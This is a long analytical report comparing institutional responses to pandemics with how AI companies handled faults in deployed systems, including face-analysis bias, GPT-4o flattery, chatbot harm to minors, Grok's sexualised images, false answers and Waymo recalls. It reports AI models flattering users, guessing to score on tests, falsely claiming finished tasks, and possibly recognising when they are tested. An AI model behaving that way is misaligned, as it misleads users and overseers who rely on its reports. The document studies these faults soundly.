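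Covid-19 shows how institutions handle the smaller of these steps, because it followed recent outbreaks of two related viruses. SARS spread from China in 2002 and 2003 and killed nearly 800 people. MERS, which doctors first identified in Saudi Arabia in 2012, caused outbreaks in hospitals there and in South Korea.

### Covid-19 as a test of gradual development

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, used the pandemic to test the hope that gradual AI development would give people time to fix problems. She named three expected advantages of gradual development: institutions can learn from experience, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the problem is serious. She argued that institutions had the chance to do all three during the pandemic and that most wasted it.

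Some of what health officials had learned from SARS did not apply to Covid-19, because people with SARS mostly infected others when they were visibly ill, whereas people with Covid-19 often did so before they had symptoms. Krakovna thought strong AI systems might differ from weak ones in a similar way. Western governments also had plenty of warning. They had at least a month to buy protective equipment and prepare tests while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it. Krakovna took this as a bad sign for AI, because these preparations were cheap and a pandemic is a much more familiar danger than a misaligned AI system. Agreement that the virus was a serious threat also came late. In March 2020 people were still calling it "just like the flu", and those who wanted early action seemed to others to be panicking.

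Shah accepted that governments had responded poorly to Covid-19 but thought AI would be different. Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for the pandemic, but he expected people to have years to make the important decisions about AI. He also argued that the pandemic had brought new problems, such as worldwide shortages, while the causes of misalignment would stay much the same as AI systems became stronger. Others pointed out that governments had failed at familiar tasks too, and Shah conceded that this weakened his second argument.

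Shah's argument about time also has a weakness, because governments had years to prepare before 2020, after SARS, swine flu and Ebola. Krakovna thought their general readiness before the pandemic was the best comparison with gradual AI development. Shah noted that AI might never produce the sense of crisis that finally made governments act. He was still willing to say that the chance of extinction under gradual development was below 80%, and probably below 50%, just because people could agree not to build powerful AI if nobody could make it safe.

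Another critic thought the virus was more like a sudden leap in AI, since AI will be visibly at work throughout the economy long before it becomes dangerous. Krakovna agreed that AI would probably improve more gradually than epidemics get worse. But she doubted that familiar AI would make people worry about much stronger AI. Someone with a household robot might say that it had never tried to take over the world, so fears of stronger AI were overblown.

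The comparison with COVID-19 may make AI risks look easier to manage than they are, because a country could protect itself from the virus even when others failed. New Zealand did so by closing its border. No country could keep out a dangerous AI system that way, so the record of the most careless institution would be more relevant than the average.

Krakovna later added more examples, some of them hopeful. She believed that governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron, a variant that appeared in November 2021, than to the original virus, which suggested institutions improve with practice. But governments had practiced on the same hazard, and some of the faster measures were poor. Canada and Britain, for example, banned travel from certain countries when Omicron was already spreading at home.

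Krakovna also thought that Covid-19 might have come from a laboratory, and that this possibility should have been a warning about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. She knew of no significant new effort to ban such research. President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for the most dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. Krakovna said the pandemic had changed her estimate of AI risk only slightly.

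### Countries that had fought SARS or MERS

South Korea handled its 2015 MERS outbreak badly. The outbreak began with one infected traveller and spread mostly in hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. According to *Infectious disease-related laws*, MERS was not yet on the country's legal list of infectious diseases, and government auditors found that officials had started tracing infections late and stopped too early.

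In a review published the next year, the health ministry concluded that tracing, isolation and quarantine had ended the outbreak without any new medicine, according to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*. South Koreans also learned that one patient diagnosed late could infect many others. The country set up an operations centre that watches for outbreaks day and night and rehearses its response. *Experiences and Lessons Learned from COVID-19 Pandemic Management in South Korea* explains that officials also gained the power to approve new tests in an emergency within one or two weeks instead of several months.

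South Korea and the United States both found their first case of Covid-19 around 20 January 2020. South Korea used an emergency power to approve a test by 7 February. It soon had 633 testing sites and could test more than 20,000 people a day, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*. The United States had had a similar power since 2004, but Congress created it mainly for biological attacks. In February 2020 that power slowed testing, because hospital and private laboratories needed federal permission to use their own tests while the government's kits were faulty.

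South Korea had not learned everything it could. *COVID-19 in South Korea* reports that many experts thought the country's preparations inadequate because it had not built specialised hospitals for infectious diseases or made its disease control agency independent. It had also learned little from other countries' experience of SARS. Although it created a division for public health crises in 2007, after the World Health Organization (WHO) urged countries to prepare, it still handled MERS badly eight years later.

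Taiwan had a serious SARS outbreak in 2003 and set up a permanent command centre the following year. On 31 December 2019 its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan, the Chinese city where Covid-19 first spread, to examine passengers before they got off.

| Place | Earlier outbreak | Preparedness rank, 2019 | Reported Covid-19 deaths per million by end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | SARS, 346 cases | Not ranked | 0.3 |
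| Vietnam | SARS, 63 cases | 50 | 0.4 |
| New Zealand | None | 35 | 5 |
| South Korea | MERS, 186 cases | 9 | 18 |
| Japan | None | 21 | 27 |
| Australia | None | 4 | 36 |
| Canada | SARS, 251 cases | 5 | 410 |
| United States | None | 1 | 1,100 |
| United Kingdom | None | 2 | 1,100 |

Taiwan, Vietnam and South Korea did very well against Covid-19, as we would expect if a serious outbreak prepares a country for a related one. But New Zealand, Japan and Australia also did well without having had a serious earlier outbreak. Canada had the largest SARS outbreak outside Asia and did much worse than any of them. After SARS, Ontario bought about 55 million respirator masks, then let them expire. Saudi Arabia, the country with the most MERS cases, had set up several new health agencies but still counted 87,000 Covid-19 cases by June 2020. It reported only 525 deaths, which *Cancer care during the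 COVID-19 pandemic* suggests may reflect its young population.

*The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared 99 countries and territories during 2020, allowing for population, age, temperature, tourism and other differences. It measured experience of SARS by the number of cases in 2002 and 2003. The results imply that a country one standard deviation higher on this measure had about 30% fewer Covid-19 cases and deaths each week.

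At least three quarters of the places in the study had had no SARS cases, so this estimate depends on at most 25 places, many in East Asia. The study estimated the effect separately for each of 49 weeks and averaged the results. The same countries tended to do well week after week, so the weekly estimates were not independent, and the evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest.

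Places near China had other advantages, such as the habit of wearing masks and perhaps some immunity from related viruses. Japan had no SARS cases, yet its Covid death rate in 2020 was only about one and a half times South Korea's, while the American rate was about sixty times South Korea's. Whatever protected Japan could also have protected its neighbours.

South Korea's tests are therefore better evidence of learning than its death rate. Its laws and official reports show that it changed its system because of MERS, and it used the new powers within weeks. The lesson was general enough to work against a virus that spread differently. Checking travellers for fever, a common precaution against SARS, misses infected people who feel well, but officials can find many of them by tracing a patient's contacts and testing them quickly. Training a chatbot not to tell one kind of lie is more like checking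 for fever, while a reliable way to detect hidden aims would be more like fast testing. Unlike a virus, though, an AI might work out that it is being tested.

### How well preparedness rankings predicted outcomes

The ranks in the table come from the Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, just before the pandemic. The index scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and the average was 40.2. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, an early study, found that neither this index nor a score based on WHO assessments predicted how quickly countries detected Covid-19 or how many people died.

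Part of the problem was the data, because countries with high scores tend to be rich, and rich countries have older populations and count deaths more fully. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found no clear link between the index and reported deaths after 300 days. When it adjusted for unreported deaths and age, it found that each additional 10% on the index was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, with a margin of error from zero to almost 20%.

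The result also depended on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the main European Union countries and Britain, those with higher scores had higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52) but lower death rates by July 2021 (−0.55).

Even with better data, preparedness rankings did not always predict how countries fared. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) studied 177 countries up to September 2021, using estimates that included unreported infections and deaths. After allowing for age, income, climate and other differences, they found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. If trust was the cause, raising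 trust between people in every country to at least Denmark's level might have prevented 40% of infections. Most of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, reached a similar conclusion from 59 countries. Countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) in 2020 and 2021. The link was weaker within the group of advanced economies and within the group of emerging economies. The study used the 2021 edition of the index, so it does not test whether anyone could have predicted the results beforehand. Countries with higher scores for early detection had fewer excess deaths in 2021, which fits South Korea's experience with testing.

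Scores like these mostly measure whether a country has plans, laws and laboratories, and they are poor evidence of whether its government will use them in time. The same caution applies to judging AI companies by their published safety policies.

### How officials choose a comparison

Before officials can apply an old lesson, they have to decide which past problem the new one resembles. Yuen Foong Khong, in *Analogies at War* (1992), used interviews and declassified documents to study how American leaders did this before they went to war in Vietnam in 1965. He concluded that they used analogies to reason about their decisions as well as to justify them. *Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015) lists the purposes Khong identified. Analogies help leaders define a situation, judge the stakes, find a policy, and assess whether each option would succeed, whether it is morally right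 and what dangers it carries.

Many of these officials compared Vietnam with Korea, where American troops had kept the South from falling to the communist North. George Ball, a senior diplomat who opposed the war, pointed instead to the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. His comparison was closer in several ways, since the French had fought in Vietnam against many of the same opponents. But the Americans had fought in Korea, and Ball lost the argument.

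According to the political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Mumford cites, politicians tend to draw on events they experienced themselves, events that marked their generation, and the last war. The historian Ernest May complained that when choosing a precedent, policy-makers "seize upon the first that comes to mind" and do not look for others. Khong likewise found that they pick cases because of superficial similarities. These conclusions come mostly from famous decisions in American foreign policy, so they do not show how often officials choose badly.

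Even a well-known case can support opposite policies. *“Afghanistanization;” the Obama Administration's Use of the Vietnam Analogy* (Hornstein, 2021) describes two lessons that Americans drew from Vietnam. One was to stay out of such wars, and the other was to use overwhelming force from the start. Hornstein argues that the Obama administration applied both in Afghanistan, first sending more troops and then trying to leave.

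Officials are unlikely to stop using analogies. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) quotes the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter, who called historical reasoning "the dominant mental methodology of real policymakers". In their book *Thinking in Time* (1986), May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt therefore tried to help officials use analogies better. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarises their advice. Officials should first write down what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone proposes an analogy, they should list its similarities to and differences from the present case, and keep discussing it if they can't find at least three of each.

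Neustadt and May also wanted officials to ask what new evidence would change their minds. They called this "Alexander's question", after Russell Alexander, the adviser who wanted to store the swine flu vaccine in 1976.

Their main success story is the Cuban missile crisis. One of President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped persuade Kennedy not to order the strike. Kennedy and his advisers dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, which they found less useful. Donato warns against giving this careful use of history all the credit for the outcome, and Sinick found many poor decisions in the same crisis.

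Listing differences does not help much if people have already made up their minds. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, wrote a memo that went through the differences between the American position in Vietnam and the French one in 1954, and concluded that the United States was much better placed. Nobody seems to have tested Neustadt and May's whole method in an experiment. The nearest evidence is Green and Armstrong's study, in which experts who listed and rated analogies made more accurate forecasts.

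### What AI policy has borrowed

In *Mission critical* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, looked to British regulators of medicines, food, finance, transport and energy for examples that AI policy could follow. It thought that no other technology was a perfect match for AI but that AI policy could learn from all of these regulators. Such regulators usually have legal powers over the companies they supervise, but AI companies have mostly borrowed practices that do not require such powers.

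Anthropic's first policy on dangerous capabilities, published in September 2023, sorts models into AI Safety Levels "modeled loosely after" the American biosafety levels for laboratories. At biosafety level 1, scientists work at open benches with microbes that don't make healthy adults ill. At level 4, they may wear sealed suits with their own air supply to handle viruses such as Ebola. Anthropic copied the idea that precautions should become stricter as the danger grows. It also promised to pause if its models became more dangerous before the matching precautions were ready.

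Anthropic loosely modeled its AI safety levels on American biosafety levels but left out most of the outside control. American health agencies recommend a level for each well-known microbe, while Anthropic tests its own models and decides which level applies. The government's biosafety manual is only advisory, but the NIH makes its own safety rules a condition of funding. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous microbes must by law register with the government and accept inspections. Anthropic also has a harder task, because biologists usually know roughly what a virus can do before they order a sample, while Anthropic has to test a new model to find out what it can do.

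The levels changed the company's behavior. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The protections included tighter security against theft of the model and filters against requests for help with biological weapons. Such costly steps are better evidence than a written promise, but no outsider could have required them, and Anthropic has since revised the policy.

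The original system sometimes fails too. In 2003 and 2004, after the SARS epidemic ended, researchers caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The researcher in Taiwan was working in a level 4 laboratory. The Beijing outbreak infected nine people and killed one of them.

AI researchers also imitated Asilomar. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held an AI conference at the same site. The conference produced 23 principles, one of which is that developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Unlike the biologists of 1975, the AI researchers did not halt any work. No funder made the principles binding, and there is little sign that they slowed any developer down.

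The AI Incident Database is modeled on aviation, which Sean McGregor's 2020 paper introducing the database cites as a mature industry that records its failures to improve safety. The database has a shared record like aviation's, but it lacks aviation's official investigators and its protection for people who report their own mistakes. Incident reporting has a good reputation in aviation, but no study seems to have measured whether AI developers repeat fewer failures because of the database.

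Proposals to license AI often draw on the regulation of nuclear power and medicines. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. OpenAI's leaders also suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an American licensing body that September, but their plan did not become law.

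Some AI companies have adopted a part of nuclear safety practice that they can follow without a regulator. The operator of a British nuclear plant has to write a safety case, a structured argument that the plant is safe enough, and the regulator can reject it. The AI companies now write similar arguments about their models, but they usually decide for themselves whether those arguments are good enough.

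American legislators have cited social media as a warning about AI. At the hearing where Altman spoke, Blumenthal said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and had an obligation to do better on AI. Jervis would expect the senators to choose this kind of comparison, because the failure was recent and many of them had taken part in it.

Congress's failure to pass laws on online privacy and children's safety seems to have influenced at least one important vote on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed limit on state AI laws from a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who led the effort, argued that Congress should not block the states when it had not passed its own laws on those earlier problems. The vote left the states free to regulate AI but did not itself create any regulation.

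The main lesson legislators have carried over is to act sooner, but they have not dealt with the reasons they failed before. They still disagree about free speech and about whether federal law should override state law, and technology companies still lobby them. Jervis similarly argued that decision-makers in general pay more attention to what happened than to why.

Comparing AI to social media also favours action on harms like those social media causes. The comparison fits a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to harm himself, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025. It fits much less well with a system that behaves well until it has enough power. Neustadt and May recommend listing the differences between cases, and one difference here is that social media companies could study their products without the products trying to mislead them.

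## How AI companies have handled faults in systems already in use

Shah gave fairness as an example of researchers dealing with a fault, but he did not say how much fairer AI systems had become. Auditors have measured this several times since 2017 for software that analyses faces. Their results also allow a rough comparison between companies that auditors had criticised by name and those they had not.

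### Face analysis before and after a public audit

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify a photographed face as a man's or a woman's. Their audit, Gender Shades, used photographs of African and European members of parliament, so that women and darker-skinned people were well represented. Microsoft's and IBM's programs and Face++, a Chinese product, made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 21 to 35% of darker-skinned women.

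The auditors sent the companies their results privately in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, while Microsoft and Face++ took just over six months. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

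| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

This comparison is close to a natural experiment, but the companies were not chosen at random, and there are no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, which may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The change within the three named companies is better evidence, because all of them had been selling products with this fault and each cut it by at least half within eight months of hearing about it.

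The companies also gave up little by making the repair. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so their products improved for users in general. The audit had reported an embarrassing figure for each company and named its rivals alongside it. So we can't infer that they would have accepted a repair that made their products worse or delayed them.

*Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon updated its software after the follow-up audit named it. On a set of celebrity photographs, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates was only 0.5 percentage points for Amazon and 0.25 points for Microsoft. It was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which the earlier audits had not covered. But Amazon's and Microsoft's programs still had large gaps on other tasks, which suggests that companies may repair only what outsiders publicly test.

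Even on the audited task, the improvement did not fully carry over to new faces. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) describes a test on photographs of professional cricketers from eight countries. Face++ misclassified 39% of the women from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies, compared with 10% of the women from Australia, England, New Zealand and South Africa. Amazon's error rates for the two groups were 18% and 5%, and Microsoft's were 12% and 4%. All three misclassified fewer than 2% of the men. Nationality is a rough guide to skin colour, the first group contained 369 women, and the photographs may have differed in quality. Still, the size of Face++'s error rate suggests that the company had not removed the cause of its errors in 2018.

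Face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, has a similar fault and a regular public test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes error rates by age, sex and race in its *FRTE Demographics*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) compares successive versions of the leading companies' programs. Overall accuracy rose quickly. Some companies also reduced the ratio of error rates between groups within two or three years of their first test, but others did not, and a few increased it. Among the ten best programs in March 2025, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that NIST's tests had helped it find and reduce these differences.

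A developer's repair also has to reach the people who use the system. In December 2025 the British government published a test of the program that police use to search about 19 million photographs of people taken into custody. According to DIGIT, the program wrongly returned a match for 5.5% of black subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 0.04% of white subjects. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) attributes the bias to "a limited set of circumstances" and adds that trained staff check every match. But the police were still running software from 2020, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that its maker had updated it several times since. The Home Office has now bought a replacement.

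Human checks have not always caught the errors. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests, mostly of black people, after false matches in the United States. In several of these cases, the police had ignored other evidence or prompted a witness.

### Flattery by chatbots

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how this happened.

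OpenAI uses several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI had some warning before it released the update. Several expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. The company went ahead because its automated tests went well and a small group of users liked the update. By Sunday 27 April it had seen enough complaints to change the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

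OpenAI withdrew a faulty model update within four days, which few manufacturers have done with a faulty product. It could do so because anyone who used the update could notice the fault and the old model was still available. OpenAI had not yet made a better version of the update.

In August, OpenAI made a more fundamental fix by training its next main model, GPT-5, to flatter users less. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, acknowledges that system prompts are easy to change but have less effect than training. OpenAI scored answers for flattery and used the score as a reward signal to discourage it. On a fixed set of test conversations, the flattery score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model. In early measurements on real traffic, flattery was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users.

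OpenAI changed the training that had produced the fault, so this is more than a surface fix. But the new training may mainly have taught the model to avoid what the scorer detects, and tests by other people have had mixed results. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites simulated 20-turn conversations in which the average intensity of flattery in the ChatGPT app fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5. That agrees with OpenAI's own figures.

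Klem and Peters themselves looked for subtler forms. They took 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from people whom other users had judged to be at fault, and gave them to four chatbots. They counted four behaviours:

- validating the user's feelings or conduct
- softening criticism
- accepting the user's account of the situation
- telling both sides of the same dispute that they were in the right

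Klem and Peters tested the last of these on another 1,000 conflicts, each told from both sides. A 2026 version of ChatGPT did at least one of these things in 81.6% of cases. Klem and Peters acknowledge that some of this is ordinary politeness. The rate was 63.6% when they used the same model through the interface OpenAI sells to software developers. Claude and Gemini were also more flattering in their consumer apps, though DeepSeek was less so. Nearly all earlier research used the developers' interfaces, so it may have underestimated how much flattery the public sees.

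The industry as a whole has made little progress on sycophancy. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for what the user was already inclined to do than against it, and this bias has shown no significant trend since 2024. OpenAI's repair therefore seems to have dealt with the crude flattery that embarrassed it in April 2025, while a milder bias remains in models from all 17 companies.

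Flattery by chatbots may do less damage than people feared. In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann with 1,500 people, those who leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after getting advice from a flattering chatbot, probably because the advice also contained useful information. When the researchers made the chatbot even more flattering, people rated it slightly less useful.

A company that wants to remove a fault may have to overrule the customers who like it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after many users complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, by which time several wrongful death lawsuits had mentioned it, as Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* reports. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including one to keep GPT-4o and retire OpenAI's chief executive, according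 to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but that could be hundreds of thousands of people. The model also remained available to developers.

### Harm to minors and distressed users

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother sued that October, and the company announced new protections the same day, including a message directing users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. Two more families sued in December, and within days the company announced a separate model for teenagers. In November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several families'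 claims.

Each step went further than the last, and in the final one the company stopped offering a popular product to minors. It took this step 13 months after the first lawsuit. The restriction keeps minors away from the model, so it depends on how well the company can identify them, and adults in distress still use the same characters.

OpenAI faced a similar claim in August 2025 from the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died that April. According to their complaint, the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations. OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that its protections could become less reliable in long exchanges. It introduced parental controls in September and updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports 65 to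 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behavior.

By the company's own measurements, between a fifth and a third of the inadequate responses remain. OpenAI estimated that month that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, so even a small remaining failure rate affects many of them. The courts have not established that chatbots caused these deaths, and people who are already in danger may be more likely to confide in one.

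In early August, before the lawsuit, OpenAI had written in the GPT-5 system card that emotional dependence was hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare. A rare fault is hard to find in testing but can still be serious. OpenAI noticed within days that its model had become too flattering, because nearly everyone encountered the fault. The failure of its protections in long conversations affected far fewer people and came to public attention only after a death and a lawsuit.

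### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI and built into his social network X. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users were posting requests for Grok to undress women in photographs, and that it was producing pictures of the women in underwear or swimwear. In late December X made it easier to edit images with Grok, and such requests multiplied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

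On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then misuse it, but the model would still produce the same images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following days, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

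Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues. They told it that the person in the picture had not consented, and often that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Grok still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later in January. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests. X had stopped Grok from posting such pictures publicly, which was the most visible part of the problem, but the model still produced them.

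The refusals by other chatbots show that xAI could have done better with existing methods. Flattery is a different case, because every company's models have that fault to some degree. A developer's willingness to repair a fault can matter more than how difficult the repair is, and an industry average would not show this.

### False answers

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it warned that the model sometimes gave plausible but incorrect answers. In June 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers for submitting a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. Unlike the other faults, false answers make a product less useful to almost every customer, so developers have had a steady commercial reason to reduce them.

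AI companies have made progress in reducing false claims. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that false claims were 26% less common in answers from the standard GPT-5 model than in those from GPT-4o, and 65% less common in answers from the GPT-5 reasoning model than in those from the earlier o3. Both comparisons used prompts like those in real conversations, with web search available.

Without web search, the models still often gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the earlier reasoning model answered 54% correctly and 46% wrongly, so it almost never declined. Its successor answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly, so it declined only about one in ten of the questions it did not get right. A smaller version of the successor answered only 22% correctly, but it declined about two-thirds of the questions it did not get right.

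In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI offered an explanation for why AI models guess when they don't know the answer. Most tests of AI models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for an admission of ignorance, so a model scores higher by guessing, like a student in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Training a model to do well on these tests rewards guessing.

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it does not answer correctly. In October 2026 the firm reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*. A month later it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. The models did not all have the same reasoning-time settings,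 and a model can score well on this measure by declining too often. Even so, Google's results suggest that a developer can now prevent most guessing. Four years after ChatGPT's launch, two of the leading companies still sold models that guessed on at least half of the questions they did not answer correctly.

Models also make false claims about their own work, a fault closer to what worries safety researchers. OpenAI's o3 sometimes reported that it had finished a task when it had not. To correct this, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks it could not complete, for instance because a tool was broken or an image was missing, and rewarded it for saying so.

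| Test | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses, missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model rightly declined | 44% | 53% |

The model improved greatly on the first three tests, which closely resemble the situations OpenAI used in training. It improved by only nine points on the last, a public benchmark of questions with false premises or missing information. Four results are too few to be sure, but we would expect this pattern if the training mostly taught the model how to behave in the situations used in training and, to a lesser extent, something general about admitting failure.

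### Driverless cars under regulation

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, works under rules that chatbot developers mostly do not face. It needs a permit from California to carry passengers without a driver, and it must report crashes to the federal road safety agency and file a recall when it finds a safety defect, even if a software update can fix it.

Waymo's overall record is good. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). This is Waymo's own comparison, but outsiders can check much of it because the company has to report its crashes.

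Some faults have been hard to remove. In September 2025 somebody filmed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, reviewed footage from its bus cameras and found about 20 similar cases since the start of the school year. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall in December covering more than 3,000 cars. But its cars kept passing stopped buses in Austin, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, began its own inquiry. None of the Austin cases had injured a child, so they would not appear in a count of crashes that caused injuries, however dangerous they were.

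On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after several of the company's cars entered a section closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month it had issued two more safety recalls and did not yet have a fix for one of them, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

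Regulation made the failure of a Waymo repair public and let an official stop the risky use while engineers kept working, although it did not make the company's first repairs more effective. The Reuters reporters who found that Grok's restrictions were not working could publish the result but could not force xAI to act.

### Comparing the responses

| Fault | Who found it | Time to first action | What prompted action | Kind of response | Recurrence |
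|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in face analysis | Outside auditors | 2 to 6 months after private notice | Publicity alongside rivals | Real improvement on the audited task | On other tasks and new faces |
| Flattery by GPT-4o | Users, after doubts among testers | 3 days | Complaints | Withdrawal, then retraining | Milder forms in all companies' models |
| Harm to minors | Families | 8 months after the first death (Character.AI), 4 months (OpenAI) | Lawsuits | Warnings and controls, then a ban for minors or retraining | Further lawsuits |
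| Sexualised images by Grok | Users and journalists | 8 months after first reports, 2 weeks after the surge | Publicity, national blocks and investigations | Limits on access and public posting | Within weeks |
| False answers | Developers | Known at launch | Customers and competition | Retraining, with rewards for guessing often left in place | Continuous; 4 to 59% in late 2026 |
| Waymo and school buses | Members of the public and a school district | About 2 months | Federal investigation | Software update and recall | Within weeks |

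These cases became well known because something went wrong in public, so they are not a fair sample. Developers also find and repair many faults before release or without announcing them. The AI Incident Database does not solve this problem, because reporters cover harms more often than the repairs that follow months later. No study of such databases seems to have measured how often developers removed the cause of a fault. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) comes closest. It traces how organisations came to abandon harmful algorithms, but it includes only abandoned ones, so it can't show how often complaints lead organisations to abandon an algorithm.

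Even so, these cases don't fit well with the most pessimistic prediction, that companies make a superficial fix and stop there. OpenAI and Character.AI both began with quick, shallow measures and later made larger changes. OpenAI retrained its model after three months and worldwide ridicule, and Character.AI made its larger changes after 13 months and more lawsuits. Nobody knows whether either company would have gone as far if the public had lost interest after the first fix.

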